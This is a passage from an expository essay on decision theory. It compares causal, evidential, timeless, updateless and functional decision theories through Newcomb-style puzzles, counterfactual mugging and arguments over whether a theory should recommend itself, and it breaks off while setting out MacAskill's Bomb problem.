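The causal theorist's most natural objection is that the money is already in the box or already missing, and no decision can change that. Martin Gardner, who wrote about the puzzle in *Scientific American*, illustrated this with a version where the box contains a large number on a piece of paper. You get the million if the number is prime, and the predictor has chosen a prime only if it expects you to take one box. You can't test whether the number is prime. Gardner said that you obviously can't turn a prime into a composite by an act of will.

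Yudkowsky agrees that you can't change the number, but he thinks you can't change the future or even your own decision either. Something changes when it is one way at one time and another way later, like an egg that is whole at 7am and broken at 8am. Tomorrow's breakfast will happen in only one way, so it has nothing to change from. When we talk about changing the future, we mean that our forecast has changed. A student who starts to study may change the forecast from failing to passing, but her future never contained a failure.

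He therefore wants decision theorists to ask what a choice determines instead of what it changes. In his sense, a choice determines an outcome if the outcome depends on which choice is made. Taking one box determines that you leave with a million dollars. It also determines that the predictor expected you to take one box, even though the prediction came earlier and your choice did not cause it.

The causal theorist can object that if the agent is part of a deterministic world, her decision was fixed long ago, so it can't determine anything. Yudkowsky replies that this objection pictures the agent as standing outside the world and watching events that would have gone the same way without her. He imagines a world in which an alien author has written a novel and makes living people act it out. If Hitler declines to start the war, hidden machinery alters his mind or gives the same ambitions to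 some other German, so decisions make no difference to how the story ends. As far as anyone knows, our world has no such machinery, and the future turns out as it does partly because of what people decide.

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* suggests that your education and upbringing determine which person makes the decision, and that what this person decides is still up to you. In the timeless procedure, the agent accordingly takes her upbringing as given when she conditions on her initial state, and treats the decision as open when she intervenes on C.

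This is a good answer to someone who thinks nobody can influence a fixed outcome, because the result of tomorrow's exam may be just as fixed as the contents of the box, and causal theorists still study. But they study because studying causes people to pass, whereas taking one box doesn't cause the predictor to have filled it. Determination in Yudkowsky's sense also seems to work in both directions. If the predictor is infallible and the box is full, it follows that the agent takes one box, so the contents of the box also determine her choice.

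Yudkowsky justifies drawing the arrow from C to the prediction, rather than the reverse, by pointing out that altering the agent's computation would change the predictor's forecast, but altering the forecast would not change the agent's decision. This asymmetry is real, but a causal theorist will notice that it holds only if we alter the agent before the predictor examines her. If we rewired her afterwards, the forecast would stay the same. TDT therefore has to treat the agent's own decision differently from such rewiring, as something the predictor's model of her already shares.

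## Does timeless decision theory recommend itself?

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that TDT recommends itself in every problem. He claims that evidential and causal agents will choose to imitate a timeless agent "on a large class of problems", but they might prefer TDT to their own theories even if it has faults of its own. He also argues that nobody can do better than Gloria, and therefore that nobody can do better than a timeless agent, but this argument covers only decision-determined problems whose mechanism the agent fully knows.

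TDT still has to recommend something in all other problems, and a timeless agent may expect to meet them.

### A timeless agent chooses her rule

TDT recommends itself in the case where CDT did not. Suppose a timeless agent can rewrite herself on Tuesday and will play Newcomb's game on Friday. The predictor is 90% accurate and either scanned her on Monday or will scan her on Wednesday. She uses TDT to choose a rule, so C is now the computation that picks the rule. A predictor who scanned her on Monday had to work out which rule she would pick on Tuesday to predict her choice on Friday, so Monday's prediction also depends on C.

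| Rule adopted on Tuesday | If scanned on Monday | If scanned on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Keep TDT | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Take one box only if scanned after the rewrite | $101,000 | $900,000 |
| Switch to CDT | $101,000 | $101,000 |

The timeless agent keeps TDT, and she would do the same on any other day. A causal agent preferred the second rule because she thought Monday's prediction would be the same whatever she did on Tuesday. The timeless agent is relying on TDT's account of what depends on her choice, but in this test each theory is judged by its own standard.

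In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, part of an exchange with Gary Drescher, Yudkowsky suggests that if TDT is reflectively consistent, a person who starts from common sense and follows Drescher's metacircular procedure would end up with TDT. He adds that this can't be right as things stand, because the theory is incomplete. He mentions two open problems: how to settle which of two reasoners moves first, and how to choose a conditional strategy when the other player is also choosing one.

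### Counterfactual mugging

Counterfactual mugging, a simpler problem that Vladimir Nesov devised in 2009, is enough to make a timeless agent want a different rule. It involves only one player and a predictor. A reliable and honest predictor, whom you will meet only once, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he predicts whether you would have paid on tails and, if so, gives you $10,000. He now tells you all this, shows you that the coin landed tails, and asks for the $100.

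Before the toss, an agent who is sure that the predictor is right would value the two policies as follows:

Pay if asked: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Refuse if asked: $0

She should therefore be willing to give up almost $4,950 for a device that would make her pay. Paying remains the better policy even if the predictor is imperfect, as long as his accuracy exceeds 50.5%. If he is right 90% of the time, paying is worth $4,450 and refusing is worth $500.

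Once the coin has landed tails, a timeless agent takes this as given. No arrow runs from C to the coin, so it stays tails whichever output she supposes. The $10,000 is then out of reach, and she compares these two amounts:

Pay: −$100

Refuse: $0

The TDT agent refuses to pay when the coin lands tails. The predictor could foresee this, so an agent like her gets nothing on heads either. Before the toss, she would have paid thousands of dollars for a rule that made her pay on tails, so TDT does not recommend itself to someone who expects this game.

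This is a milder failing than paying to move a switch back and forth. The agent with the Allais preferences learned nothing relevant to where the switch should be, whereas this agent learns that the coin landed tails, which makes paying a pure loss. She is therefore reflectively but not dynamically inconsistent. Someone who regrets buying fire insurance because her house didn't burn down is in a similar position, except that she paid the premium before she knew whether it would.

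A defender of TDT can also point out that the problem isn't decision-determined. When the coin lands heads, nobody asks the agent for $100, so she is rewarded for a decision she never faces. This is correct, but it defends only the manuscript's claim, not the theory itself. Yudkowsky didn't let causal theorists defend CDT by counting only action-determined problems as fair, and someone who wants a still wider class of fair problems can likewise reject his restriction to decision-determined ones.

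### What a timeless agent would become

Suppose a timeless agent can rewrite herself on Tuesday and expects an infallible mugger on Friday. He may use a coin that she already knows landed tails, or one whose result she doesn't know. On Tuesday, she values three rules like this:

| Rule adopted on Tuesday | Coin she already knows landed tails | Coin she knows nothing about |
|---|---|---|
| Keep TDT | $0 | $0 |
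| Pay whenever asked | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Pay only if she didn't know the result on Tuesday | $0 | $4,950 |

She adopts the third rule. It doesn't matter whether the second coin has already been tossed, since all that counts is what she knows.

The resulting rule closely resembles CDT's successor rule, but uses Tuesday's beliefs instead of Tuesday's causal relations. Like CDT's successor rule, it recommends itself and contains an arbitrary date. Because of that date, two timeless agents will respond differently to the same mugger if one rewrites itself before a coin toss and the other after it.

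### Does she leave the thousand in the transparent box?

Yudkowsky argues in the manuscript that any reflectively consistent theory must leave the thousand dollars behind when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the large one is full. The coin case might make you doubt that TDT does this. A timeless agent can see the million as clearly as she sees that the coin landed tails, and if she holds both facts fixed, she will take the extra thousand.

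What decides the matter is the rule that *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* gives for Parfit's hitchhiker, who recomputes whether the driver would have rescued her. The contents of the box depend on C just as the rescue does. Let the predictor be infallible, and let it fill the box only if it expects the agent to leave the thousand on seeing a full box:

Leave the thousand: the box would be full, and she gets $1,000,000

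Take both: the box would be empty, and she gets $1,000

So with this rule, TDT leaves the thousand. The agent may revise an observed fact if it lies downstream of C, but the result of the coin flip doesn't, so she may not revise it.

The rule fits awkwardly with the instruction to take the initial state of the computation as given. Her memory of seeing a million dollars is part of that state. If she kept it fixed, the box would be full in both lines and she would take both boxes. She has to stop treating the memory as fixed and imagine that a computation that receives the sight of a full box outputs "take both" even though no box is full. The computation then occurs only in the predictor's model of her. This makes sense if the predictor models her response to a full box, but it shows that her decision depends heavily on which part of her situation she identifies with C.

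The same reasoning can also lose an agent money. Suppose that the predictor is 90% accurate and fills the box if it expects the agent to leave the thousand on seeing an *empty* box. A timeless agent who sees an empty box reasons that it would probably have been full if she were someone who leaves the thousand, so she leaves the thousand and gets nothing. This happens to one such agent in ten, but the other nine get the million, so she would have bound herself beforehand to leave the thousand.

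### When does one computation depend on another?

All these calculations start with a graph that somebody has already drawn. TDT specifies how the agent should use the arrows that leave C, but not how to find them. Yudkowsky admits in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* that it will be hard to write an algorithm for finding them. Computers can learn only small causal networks from data, and he calls the general task of finding the causal structure of reality "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a machine with general intelligence. Adding nodes for unknown mathematical results makes the task harder still. He thinks people can nonetheless see what the graph for Newcomb's problem must look like, and he invites anyone who disagrees to produce another graph that fits the same facts.

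His calculator example shows why the difficulty isn't just practical. One calculator multiplies 678 by 987 and another multiplies 987 by 678. They go through different steps, but a single node can stand for both results. A third calculator multiplies 678 by 988. The correct answer is 669,186 for the first two and 669,864 for the third. If the first product were 669,168 instead, you could add 678, since 988 is one more than 987, and conclude that the third calculator would display 669,846. You could also say that the third multiplication hasn't changed, so the calculator would still display 669,864.

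We can't use arithmetic to decide which answer is right, because the supposition is false and contradicts the rest of arithmetic, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. A timeless agent makes this kind of supposition whenever she considers an act she will not choose, since her program has only one possible output. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible antecedent a counterpossible, while writers on TDT usually speak of logical counterfactuals. It is easy to say what would follow for an exact copy of the agent, but for a stranger who reasons somewhat as she does, it is as hard as it was for the third calculator.

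Drescher raised this difficulty in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010). According to *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, the agent treats her choice as determining her own computation and "other computations dependent on that logical computation". Drescher's counterexample, which again uses transparent boxes, challenges a natural reading of "dependent", on which a computation D depends on C if supposing an output for C lets you infer something new about D's output.

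The predictor correctly calculates whether the agent would leave the thousand on seeing a full box. It also calculates whether a certain distant digit of pi is zero. The agent can't compute the digit and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is zero. The predictor fills the large box if exactly one of the two answers is yes.

An agent who leaves the thousand therefore finds a full box unless the digit is zero, which gives her a 90% chance of the million. An agent who takes both finds a full box only if the digit is zero, so her chance is 10% and leaving the thousand is the better policy.

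But now suppose she is looking at a full box. She reasons that if C outputs "leave it", the digit can't be zero, because otherwise the box would be empty. If C outputs "take both", the digit must be zero. By the inferential reading, then, the digit of pi depends on her choice, and she draws an arrow to it from C. When she recomputes everything downstream, the prediction and the digit change together and the box stays full:

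Leave the thousand: $1,000,000

Take both: $1,001,000

She takes both, and before she saw the boxes she would have paid a great deal to prevent this.

Her choice does not determine a digit of pi. She could infer the digit from her choice only because she had already seen the box, just as someone who knows that the sidewalk is wet can infer from a broken sprinkler that it rained. A graph drawn before she looked would have no arrow from C to the digit. An agent therefore seems to need to distinguish what depends on her choice from what she can only infer from it. This is the distinction between causation and evidence that started the dispute, now applied to mathematics.

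### Acts that you can prove you won't perform

One might hope to do without graphs altogether and let the agent prove what would follow from each act. The trouble with this approach shows up in a very easy decision, known as the five-and-ten problem. A program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own source code, and it looks through possible proofs for a statement that assigns an amount of money to each act. When it finds one, it performs the act with the larger amount. Consider this statement, S:

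If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0.

Suppose the program finds a proof of S before it finds anything else. It then takes the $5, which makes the first half of S true. The second half is also true, because the program never takes the $10, and in standard logic "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false. So S is true because the program found a proof of it and acted on that proof.

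Such a proof can exist. The program can follow the reasoning above, so with a suitable search order it can prove that if S is provable, then S is true. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, any ordinary formal system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. The program therefore finds a proof of S and takes the smaller bill.

One remedy is to have the program first look for proofs that it will not perform some act, and to perform that act at once if it finds one. If its logic is sound, it will never find one, because performing the act would make the proof's conclusion false. This stops the program from ruling out the $10 too early, but it doesn't give the program the information it needed about what would follow from taking the $10.

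TDT handles the two bills easily. While the agent supposes that C outputs "take the $10", TDT does not let her reason backward to why it did so, and the graph has an arrow from taking the bill to having $10. Drescher illustrates the error this prevents with a person who crosses the road only when it is safe. If she infers from "suppose I cross" that the road must be safe, she will walk into traffic. But the graph protects her only because a human drew it correctly, and proofs were meant to remove the need for a human to draw it.

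### Updateless decision theory

The computer engineer Wei Dai published the first version of updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009, without having seen the details of TDT. He imagines an artificial intelligence whose program, S, takes everything it remembers and observes as input and returns an act. The world is also a program, which runs S at certain points. If S returns "pay" for a given input, "pay" appears wherever the world program runs S on that input or runs another program that logically must give the same answer.

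The agent has a list of the world programs that might be real, and a weight for each. For every possible output, it estimates how all those programs would run, and it picks the output with the highest weighted utility. It never removes a program from the list because of something it has seen. In later versions it chooses a whole policy, with an act for every input. We can write the value of a policy π as

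V(π) = Σ P₀(o for policy π) × U(o)

where P₀ contains the agent's beliefs before any observation.

To apply this to the mugging, suppose the agent starts with $100. If its policy is to pay, it ends with $10,100 on heads and nothing on tails, an average of $5,050. If its policy is to refuse, it ends with $100 either way. The agent pays even after seeing that the coin landed tails, because it still weights heads and tails equally.

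Dai uses an urn of five red and five white balls to show that an agent who never updates can still learn. Balls are drawn without replacement. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and a scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities. Suppose the first ball is red. What the agent says next affects its score only in worlds where the first ball was red, and in those worlds four of the remaining nine balls are red. The best policy is therefore to say 4/9, as an ordinary Bayesian would after updating. In general, the two kinds of agent agree whenever an agent's action after an observation makes a difference only in worlds where it makes that observation. They disagree when someone in another world predicts what the agent would do in this one.

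Distinguishing between learning a fact and acting on it also solves some of the problems with free information. In Optional Newcomb, an updateless agent has no reason to pay to avoid looking into the box, because looking gives her more policies to choose from, including ignoring what she sees.

Dai and Yudkowsky disagreed over how an agent should work out what would happen if it followed a given policy. Dai would add "my program is equivalent to this policy" as a temporary axiom and recalculate what is likely, which resembles evidential reasoning. Yudkowsky would set the program's output directly in a causal graph, as in TDT. As with Meacham's cohesive decision theory, whether the agent eats chocolate in Newcomb's Soda depends on which method it uses. Dai's version also requires the agent to have what he calls a "mathematical intuition" about what would follow from each output. He assumes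 the agent has this intuition and lists it among the unsolved problems, so UDT gets no further than TDT on the question about the third calculator.

### Does UDT recommend itself, and by whose beliefs?

If we grant the agent this intuition, UDT passes the test in problems where her outcome depends on what she would do in each situation and not on how she reasons. Any rule she might adopt gives her some policy, and by the beliefs in P₀, no policy is better than the one she already has. She uses P₀ at every moment, so she gives the same answer before the coin toss, after it and thirty years later. She can still fail in other problems, such as the Alphabetical Box.

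The endorsement holds only relative to P₀. Suppose an agent with ordinary updated beliefs is asked for $100 after tails. If she considers adopting UDT at that moment, she expects it to cost her $100, so she would reject it, just as a UDT agent would reject her rule. UDT doesn't depend on an arbitrary day, as the successor rules do, but it needs a starting point for the agent's beliefs, and its defenders have to explain why that starting point should govern her for the rest of her life.

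The starting point can change what she does. If h is the probability that P₀ gives to heads, paying is the better policy when

h × $10,000 > (1 − h) × $100

which holds if h is greater than 1/101, or about 1%. Two updateless agents can agree about every fact, including that the coin landed tails, and still give the mugger different answers because one of them started out thinking heads very unlikely. Neither can persuade the other with evidence, since neither revises P₀. Meacham's preferred starting point, the credences an agent ought to have if she had no evidence, would make the two agree, provided there is a single correct set of such credences.

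An updateless agent may have to pay even when she has known the relevant facts all her life. Suppose a reliable predictor says that he would have given you $10,000 if the Moon had turned out to have a breathable atmosphere, provided you would pay him $100 if it didn't. If the prior P₀ gives the atmosphere a probability above 1%, UDT recommends paying, even if you are certain that this policy will only lose you money from now on. In the coin-toss case, you would have been glad to have the policy shortly before the toss, but in the Moon case there may never have been such a time, because you may have known the facts before you had heard of predictors.

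The agent can extend this even to mathematics. Yudkowsky finds UDT "even stranger" than his own theory because it counts copies of the agent that a predictor imagines in universes that cannot exist, such as one in which the third decimal digit of pi is 3. Suppose a mugger uses a digit of pi in place of a coin. The digit is odd, so he asks for $100. If it had been even, he would have given $10,000 to an agent who would pay when it was odd. Before calculating the digit, the agent gave odd and even 50% each and would have bound herself to pay. Afterward, she knows that an even digit was never logically possible. If she pays, she gives up $100 for the sake of an impossible case, but if she refuses, she fails in much the same way as TDT, because she would have wanted a different rule before she did the calculation.

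### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares presented functional decision theory in 2017 as the successor to both TDT and UDT. An agent who follows it asks which output of her decision function would lead to the best outcome. A function pairs inputs with outputs, regardless of the steps a machine uses to compute them, so two differently built calculators that multiply the same numbers compute the same function. This makes it a little clearer than in TDT what a prediction has to share with the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an outcome depends "subjunctively" on the function if a different output would have changed the outcome.

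Proponents' main argument, as the critical review *On Functional Decision Theory* summarises it, is that we should judge whether a pattern of behavior is rational by how good it is for the agent. People who leave the thousand in the transparent box end up much richer than people who take it, so on this view they are rational. The review agrees that they are richer but holds that they are irrational.

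Whether functional decision theory recommends itself depends on the version. If the agent first updates on what she sees and then chooses an act, she refuses to pay the mugger for the same reason a timeless agent does. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which she chooses a policy. If she also evaluates policies by the beliefs she had before her observations, she pays, and she approves of her rule for the same reason an updateless agent does. She then faces the same question about where those beliefs come from.

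The 2017 theory also inherits the need for logical counterfactuals. Given a graph of what depends on what, Yudkowsky and Soares can state the theory precisely, but they don't have a general procedure for producing the graph. So nobody can test whether the theory recommends itself on problems where the dependencies are unclear.

### Thinking too long

Even an agent with a perfect graph can do worse because she can reason well. Drescher also devised a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, which a discussion in *All of Gary_Drescher's Comments + Replies* dates to April 2010. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't run the agent's program, so it has to reason about her in general terms, but she can run the predictor's program and learn what it predicted before she chooses.

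Suppose she does this. Whichever prediction she finds, she treats it as a known mathematical fact and takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this without simulating her, since it only has to know that she will look up its answer and treat it as fixed. It therefore leaves the box empty, and she gets $1,000. An agent with a slower computer, who can't work out the prediction and sees that it depends on how agents like her choose, takes one box and gets the million.

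This is like looking into a transparent box, except that the agent learns the contents by calculation. An agent who ignores her observations but not her calculations still faces the same problem. In a comment on Chris_Leong's *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* (2018), jessicata proposes that an agent be updateless about logic too. The agent would commit to a policy "early in logical time" (after little reasoning) whenever this raises her expected utility. Even a weak predictor could then follow her thinking far enough to see that she will take one box.

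It is hard to say how early a reasoner should commit to a policy. Almost anyone can predict a reasoner who has proved almost nothing, but she also knows very little about what her policy will lead to. If she commits before she has worked out that 678 × 987 is 669,186, she may bind herself to bets she would have refused after a minute of multiplication. If she waits until she has done all the mathematics she can, she faces the Agent Simulates Predictor problem again. She would like to be updateless about some calculations and learn from others, but to choose well which to learn from, she would have to know in advance roughly how they come out.

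The timing matters more when other reasoners are involved. Suppose two agents are dividing $10. Each demands an amount, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than $10. One agent considers committing to demand $8 whatever she learns about the other. If the alternative is an even split, the commitment is worth making when she thinks the other agent is more than 62.5% likely to find out about it and settle for $2. If the two run the same program, the problem is easy for TDT and its successors. Both demands depend on C, and two demands of $8 would leave the agents with nothing, so each demands $5.

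If the agents are merely similar, applying the theories requires knowing how far one agent's demand depends on the other's, and there is no agreed way to calculate this. Each may decide, before thinking much about her opponent, that the opponent will probably give in. Both then demand $8, and both get nothing. Neither would want to abandon her policy after learning what the other did, because she chose it using beliefs that she doesn't revise. UDT's supporters have said that it removes conflicts between an agent's earlier and later choices in single-agent problems, and that games with several agents remain an open problem. One critic found this an odd success, because in ordinary game theory such conflicts arise from the presence of other players.

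## Whether self-recommendation is a good standard

Evidential, causal and timeless agents would each pay to have a different decision rule in some problems. A defender of EDT, CDT or TDT can accept this and deny that it matters. She might say that a decision theory is supposed to tell you which acts are rational, and that it can do so correctly even if you would be better off following another theory.

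### Why a correct theory should permit its own use

Pettigrew thinks that no self-undermining theory can be correct. He reaches this view by criticizing an older kind of argument, which describes a series of choices in which a theory's followers are sure to do worse than they could have. Suppose you face two choices, and in each you can take 1 unit of utility for certain or gamble on tomorrow's weather. The first gamble gives you 3 units if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. The second gives you 3 units if it stays dry and nothing if it rains. A follower of maximin, which compares options only by their worst outcomes, takes the certain unit both times and gets 2 units. Someone who gambled both times would get exactly 3 in any weather.

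Pettigrew objects that maximin might make up for this loss in other problems, just as a tool that does one job badly can still be worth owning. To find out, we would have to weigh maximin's good results against its bad ones across all the problems an agent might face. But we need a decision theory to weigh uncertain results, and using a rival theory would beg the question against maximin. He concludes that we must evaluate each theory by its own standard.

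He also has a more direct argument:

1. If a theory is correct, then whatever it prohibits is irrational.
2. A self-undermining theory prohibits its own use.
3. So if a self-undermining theory were correct, it would be irrational to use the correct theory.
4. But it can never be irrational for an ideal agent to use the correct theory.

The word "ideal" excludes people who would find the theory too complicated to apply. It also has to exclude people like Meacham's agent, who knows she will forget how a coin landed, since the fault lies in her memory.

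Expected utility theory passes Pettigrew's test. We can write the value of having a rule as

V(rule) = Σ P(D) × Σ P(s) × U(the rule's choice in D, if s is true)

where D is a decision problem the agent might face and s is a state of the world. The inner sum is the expected utility of whatever the rule chooses in D. Expected utility theory makes this sum as large as possible in every problem, so no other rule can have a higher average, however likely the agent thinks each problem is.

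### A theory that fails

The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory does not always recommend itself. It allows people to give extra weight to bad outcomes, which permits the preferences in Allais's pair of choices. To value a gamble, you start with its worst outcome and add each improvement, multiplied by a weight R(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If R(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have R(p) = p². She values a coin toss for 3 units or nothing at 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so she would rather have 1 unit for certain.

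A single bet is enough to make her want a different rule. Suppose that utility equals dollars, and that a ticket costing $5 pays $100 if a certain horse wins, which she thinks is 30% likely. If someone offers her the ticket, she values buying it at

−$5 + 0.3² × $100 = $4

so she buys. Now consider her position that morning, when she thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone will offer her the ticket. If her rule is to buy, she has a 35% chance of losing $5, a 50% chance of breaking even and a 15% chance of gaining $95. She values this rule at

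−$5 + 0.65² × $5 + 0.15² × $95 ≈ −$0.75

In the morning she values a rule of refusing at $0, so she wants to be someone who refuses. Her chance of winning the bet is half as large in the morning as when she gets the offer, but she squares it, so its weight is a quarter as large. An ordinary expected utility maximizer values buying at $25 when she gets the offer and at $12.50 in the morning, so she has no such conflict.

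Pettigrew used a computer to find the same kind of failure for agents who think that all choices between two options with utilities from 0 to 1 are equally likely. An agent who has a credence of 30% in one of two states and squares her probabilities would rather raise them to some power between 1.2 and 2. This would make her less cautious, though still more cautious than an expected utility maximizer. He has not proved that every risk-sensitive version of Buchak's theory fails.

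A defender of Buchak's theory may not be very worried by this. The conflict over the ticket closely resembles the one over the Allais switch, and anyone who thinks the Allais preferences are rational has already accepted that a sensible person may plan one thing and then choose another. Pettigrew's direct argument is meant to show that the defender shouldn't accept this.

Pettigrew has since changed his mind about another group of theories, which represent an uncertain agent by a range of probabilities, for example 40% to 60% for rain. On these theories, she should reject an option only if some alternative is better at every probability in the range. In 2023, he argued that nearly all such rules undermine themselves. Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, conclude that the popular ones never straightforwardly do. However, these rules often require the agent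 to pick among her permitted options as an expected utility maximizer would, and often prohibit picking at random. Theories that accommodate risk still undermine themselves when the agent is uncertain about future decisions in certain ways.

### Predictors and the missing premise

Pettigrew's results do not apply to Newcomb's problem, because he assumes that acts are independent of the state of the world. He also assumes that a rule affects the agent only through the options it picks. Under these assumptions, EDT, CDT and TDT all agree with ordinary expected utility theory, so they all recommend themselves. He leaves open whether EDT and CDT recommend themselves without these assumptions.

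His direct argument has no such restriction, but its fourth step is much less plausible when there are predictors. If a theory affects you only through the acts it selects, using the one that selects the right acts hardly seems like a mistake. But a predictor can also reward or punish you for being disposed to choose as the theory says. If someone will pay you not to use the correct theory, that alone may make using it irrational. Causal theorists say this about Newcomb's problem, so the argument relies on a premise they reject.

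Meacham makes a weaker claim for the test. He calls it "a nice feature" of a rule that it recommends itself from many perspectives, and thinks that because EDT and CDT fail the test, we have some reason to look for another rule. Skyrms's original version was also modest, since a rule could pass in some worlds and fail in others.

### Judging theories by their followers' success

Greene suggests that we judge decision theories by how well their followers do. A pharmacologist gives patients different drugs and compares how they recover. He thinks decision theorists should similarly imagine giving agents different theories and compare the results.

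He takes the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked pairs of people to name heads or tails without communicating. Both won a prize if they named the same side. Under standard game theory, they should choose at random, which wins half the time, but most people say "heads" and do better. Schelling thought the best rule anyone could find for such a game was rational, whatever its justification.

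Greene describes two experiments on Newcomb's problem. The first varies people's acts while holding the prediction fixed, and those who take both boxes always get $1,000 more. The second varies people's decision theories and lets the predictor respond, and those with one-boxing theories get far more on average. On this account, one-boxers and causal theorists can agree about expected utility but disagree about whether to experiment on acts or on theories.

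When the agent is uncertain, a real experiment would also reflect her mistakes, so Greene stipulates that her credences match the true chances. In the smoking version of Solomon's problem, people then develop the lesion at the same rate whatever they do and whatever theory they follow, so those who refuse to smoke only lose the pleasure. Greene's standard thus favors one-boxing and smoking, as TDT does. It also favors leaving the thousand in the transparent box and buying the coin that Death cannot predict.

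He experiments on theories because he thinks rationality shouldn't be a handicap. If everyone had the same abilities, accurate beliefs and average luck, we would expect the most rational people to do best. Like Yudkowsky, he excludes problems that reward people for following a particular theory.

This is a reasonable expectation, but Greene's experiment depends on timing, just as the self-recommendation test does. If we hand out the theories after the predictor has left, two-boxing theories earn $1,000 more. A causal theorist will prefer this version of the experiment because it matches the position of someone looking at the boxes.

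### Schwarz's referee report

Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar complaint in *On Functional Decision Theory*, his report advising a philosophy journal to ask Yudkowsky and Soares for major revisions. They claim that their agents outperform others, but he thinks this depends on what we compare. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay her $1, and you will never be in such a situation again. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay, since "not being blackmailed" is no longer one of your options. Causal agents do much better among people who have already received the threat, though functional agents may do better over their whole lives because they receive fewer threats.

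Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to fair problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do. Schwarz replies that each side can interpret "depends" in its own way. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the payoff also depends on what is already in the box.

He also describes a case, Procreation, in which functional agents seem to do worse over their whole lives. You are deciding whether to have children, and you know that having them would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and used functional decision theory. You would rather be miserable than never have existed. To put numbers on this, let a happy life be worth 10, a miserable life 8 and not existing 0, and suppose that if the theory recommended childlessness, there is a 50% chance that you would never have been born:

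Have children: 8

Don't have children: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

So you have children and are miserable, although a causal agent in your place would be childless and happy. One reader objected that the story is inconsistent because it requires an endless line of ancestors who all reasoned this way. Schwarz replied that he meant only that the father's choice was probably the same.

In the Procreation case, if your father's choice of decision rule would also have matched yours, functional decision theory recommends that you keep following it, by the same calculation that recommends having children. A theory can therefore recommend itself even though its followers lead worse lives than they needed to. A supporter would reply that this compares only people who exist and ignores everyone the other rule would have prevented from being born.

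Schwarz suggests that we could get many of the benefits of functional decision theory by changing what agents care about. An agent who follows causal decision theory but hates giving in to threats will refuse to pay a blackmailer. If she cares as much about her copy as about herself, she will also cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating gives the pair a total of 4 instead of 3 if the copy cooperates, and 3 instead of 2 if it defects. She will still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but Schwarz thinks people almost never face such choices. His suggestion doesn't tell a selfish agent what to do, though it may be good advice for raising children.

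### Parfit on rational irrationality

Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument that a theory can be true even if it tells you not to follow it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he adapts another idea of Schelling's. A robber breaks into your house and threatens to kill your children unless you open your safe. The police are on their way but won't arrive for several minutes. You take a drug that briefly makes you wildly irrational, then tell the robber that you love your children, so he should go ahead and kill them. He sees that threats can't influence you, so his best option is to run away.

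As in his reply to Gauthier, Parfit thinks that taking the drug was rational but that what you did under its influence was not. He calls a theory "self-effacing" if it implies that people should believe some other theory, and he argues that this doesn't make it false. If Satan made everyone who believed the true theory of rationality do badly by its own standard, the theory would imply that people should stop believing it, but Satan's punishment wouldn't make it false.

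Most one-boxers would reject the Satan example as unfair, because Satan punishes people for their beliefs, not their choices. The robber example is harder for them to dismiss, since the robber cares only about how you will respond to his threats. But a one-boxer may reply that if robbers can tell who will give in to a threat, refusing to open the safe was the rational policy all along, and you shouldn't have needed a drug to follow it.

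### What makes an act rational, and how to decide

Moral philosophers draw a related distinction between a criterion of rightness, which defines what makes an act right, and a decision procedure, which is a way of deciding what to do. A utilitarian can consistently believe that the right act is always the one that produces the most happiness, and also that people who keep calculating happiness produce less of it.

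CDT can also be read as a criterion or as a procedure. The criterion is that an act is rational only if no alternative has a higher causal expected utility. The procedure is to calculate these values and pick the act with the highest. Someone who accepts the criterion can still advise you not to use the procedure if you are about to meet Newcomb's predictor.

In 2019, supporters and critics of functional decision theory debated this distinction online. Some thought the two sides had been addressing different questions. Academic philosophers mostly want to know what makes a decision rational, while AI researchers want to know which procedure to build into a machine. People who favor CDT often agree that we shouldn't build machines that always follow it. If you are programming two identical machines to play the Prisoner's Dilemma and want both to do well, CDT recommends making them cooperate,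 because your decision causes both of their acts, but if you are one of the machines, it recommends defecting. Others replied that a good decision is the same thing in a brain and in a computer, so a theory that is bad for machines should worry us too.

The critics pointed out that the case against CDT needs an extra premise. Agents who use CDT as a procedure can expect to do worse than some others, so we may conclude that they should use a different procedure. To conclude that CDT is false as a criterion, we must also assume that a true criterion never tells people to use a procedure that violates it. This premise is the fourth step of Pettigrew's argument, and Parfit denies it.

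Supporters of functional decision theory answered that they didn't need this premise, because causal agents would adopt CDT's successor rule and that rule earns less than theirs. But this comparison also depends on how we measure success. The successor rule earns less only if we count cases where the prediction or copy was made before the agent adopted the rule, and causal theorists think we shouldn't count those cases.

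### Bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) proposes that every decision theory should satisfy a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, if you are certain what state the world is in and what each act will get you, you should choose the act with the highest utility.

His example is a problem called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and if you take that box you will slowly burn to death. Taking the right box costs you $100. A predictor put the bomb there because it simulated you and expected you to take the right box. If it had expected you to take the left box, it would not have put a bomb there. It is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the only person left in the universe, and no one will predict your choices again.

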